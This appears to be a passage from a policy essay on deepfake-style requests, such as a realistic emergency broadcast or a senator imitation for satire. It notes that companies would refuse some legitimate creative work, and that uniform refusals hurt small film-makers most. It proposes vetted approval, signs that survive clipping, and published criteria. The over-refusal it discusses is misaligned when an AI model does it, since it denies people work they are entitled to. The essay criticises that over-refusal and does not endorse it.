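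Companies would still refuse to help with some good work. A drama about a living president may need a realistic emergency broadcast, and a deadpan satirist may need a convincing imitation of a senator for the first ten seconds. Actors could still play these parts. But if every large company refused the same requests, small film-makers would suffer most, since they have the least money for actors and make-up. For such cases, a company could approve individual projects after checking who is making them and how they will be released. It could also check whether any scene that would be dangerous if believed could include a sign that it isn't real, one that would remain in any short clip. The company should publish its criteria, so that a student film-maker has the same chance of approval as a studio.
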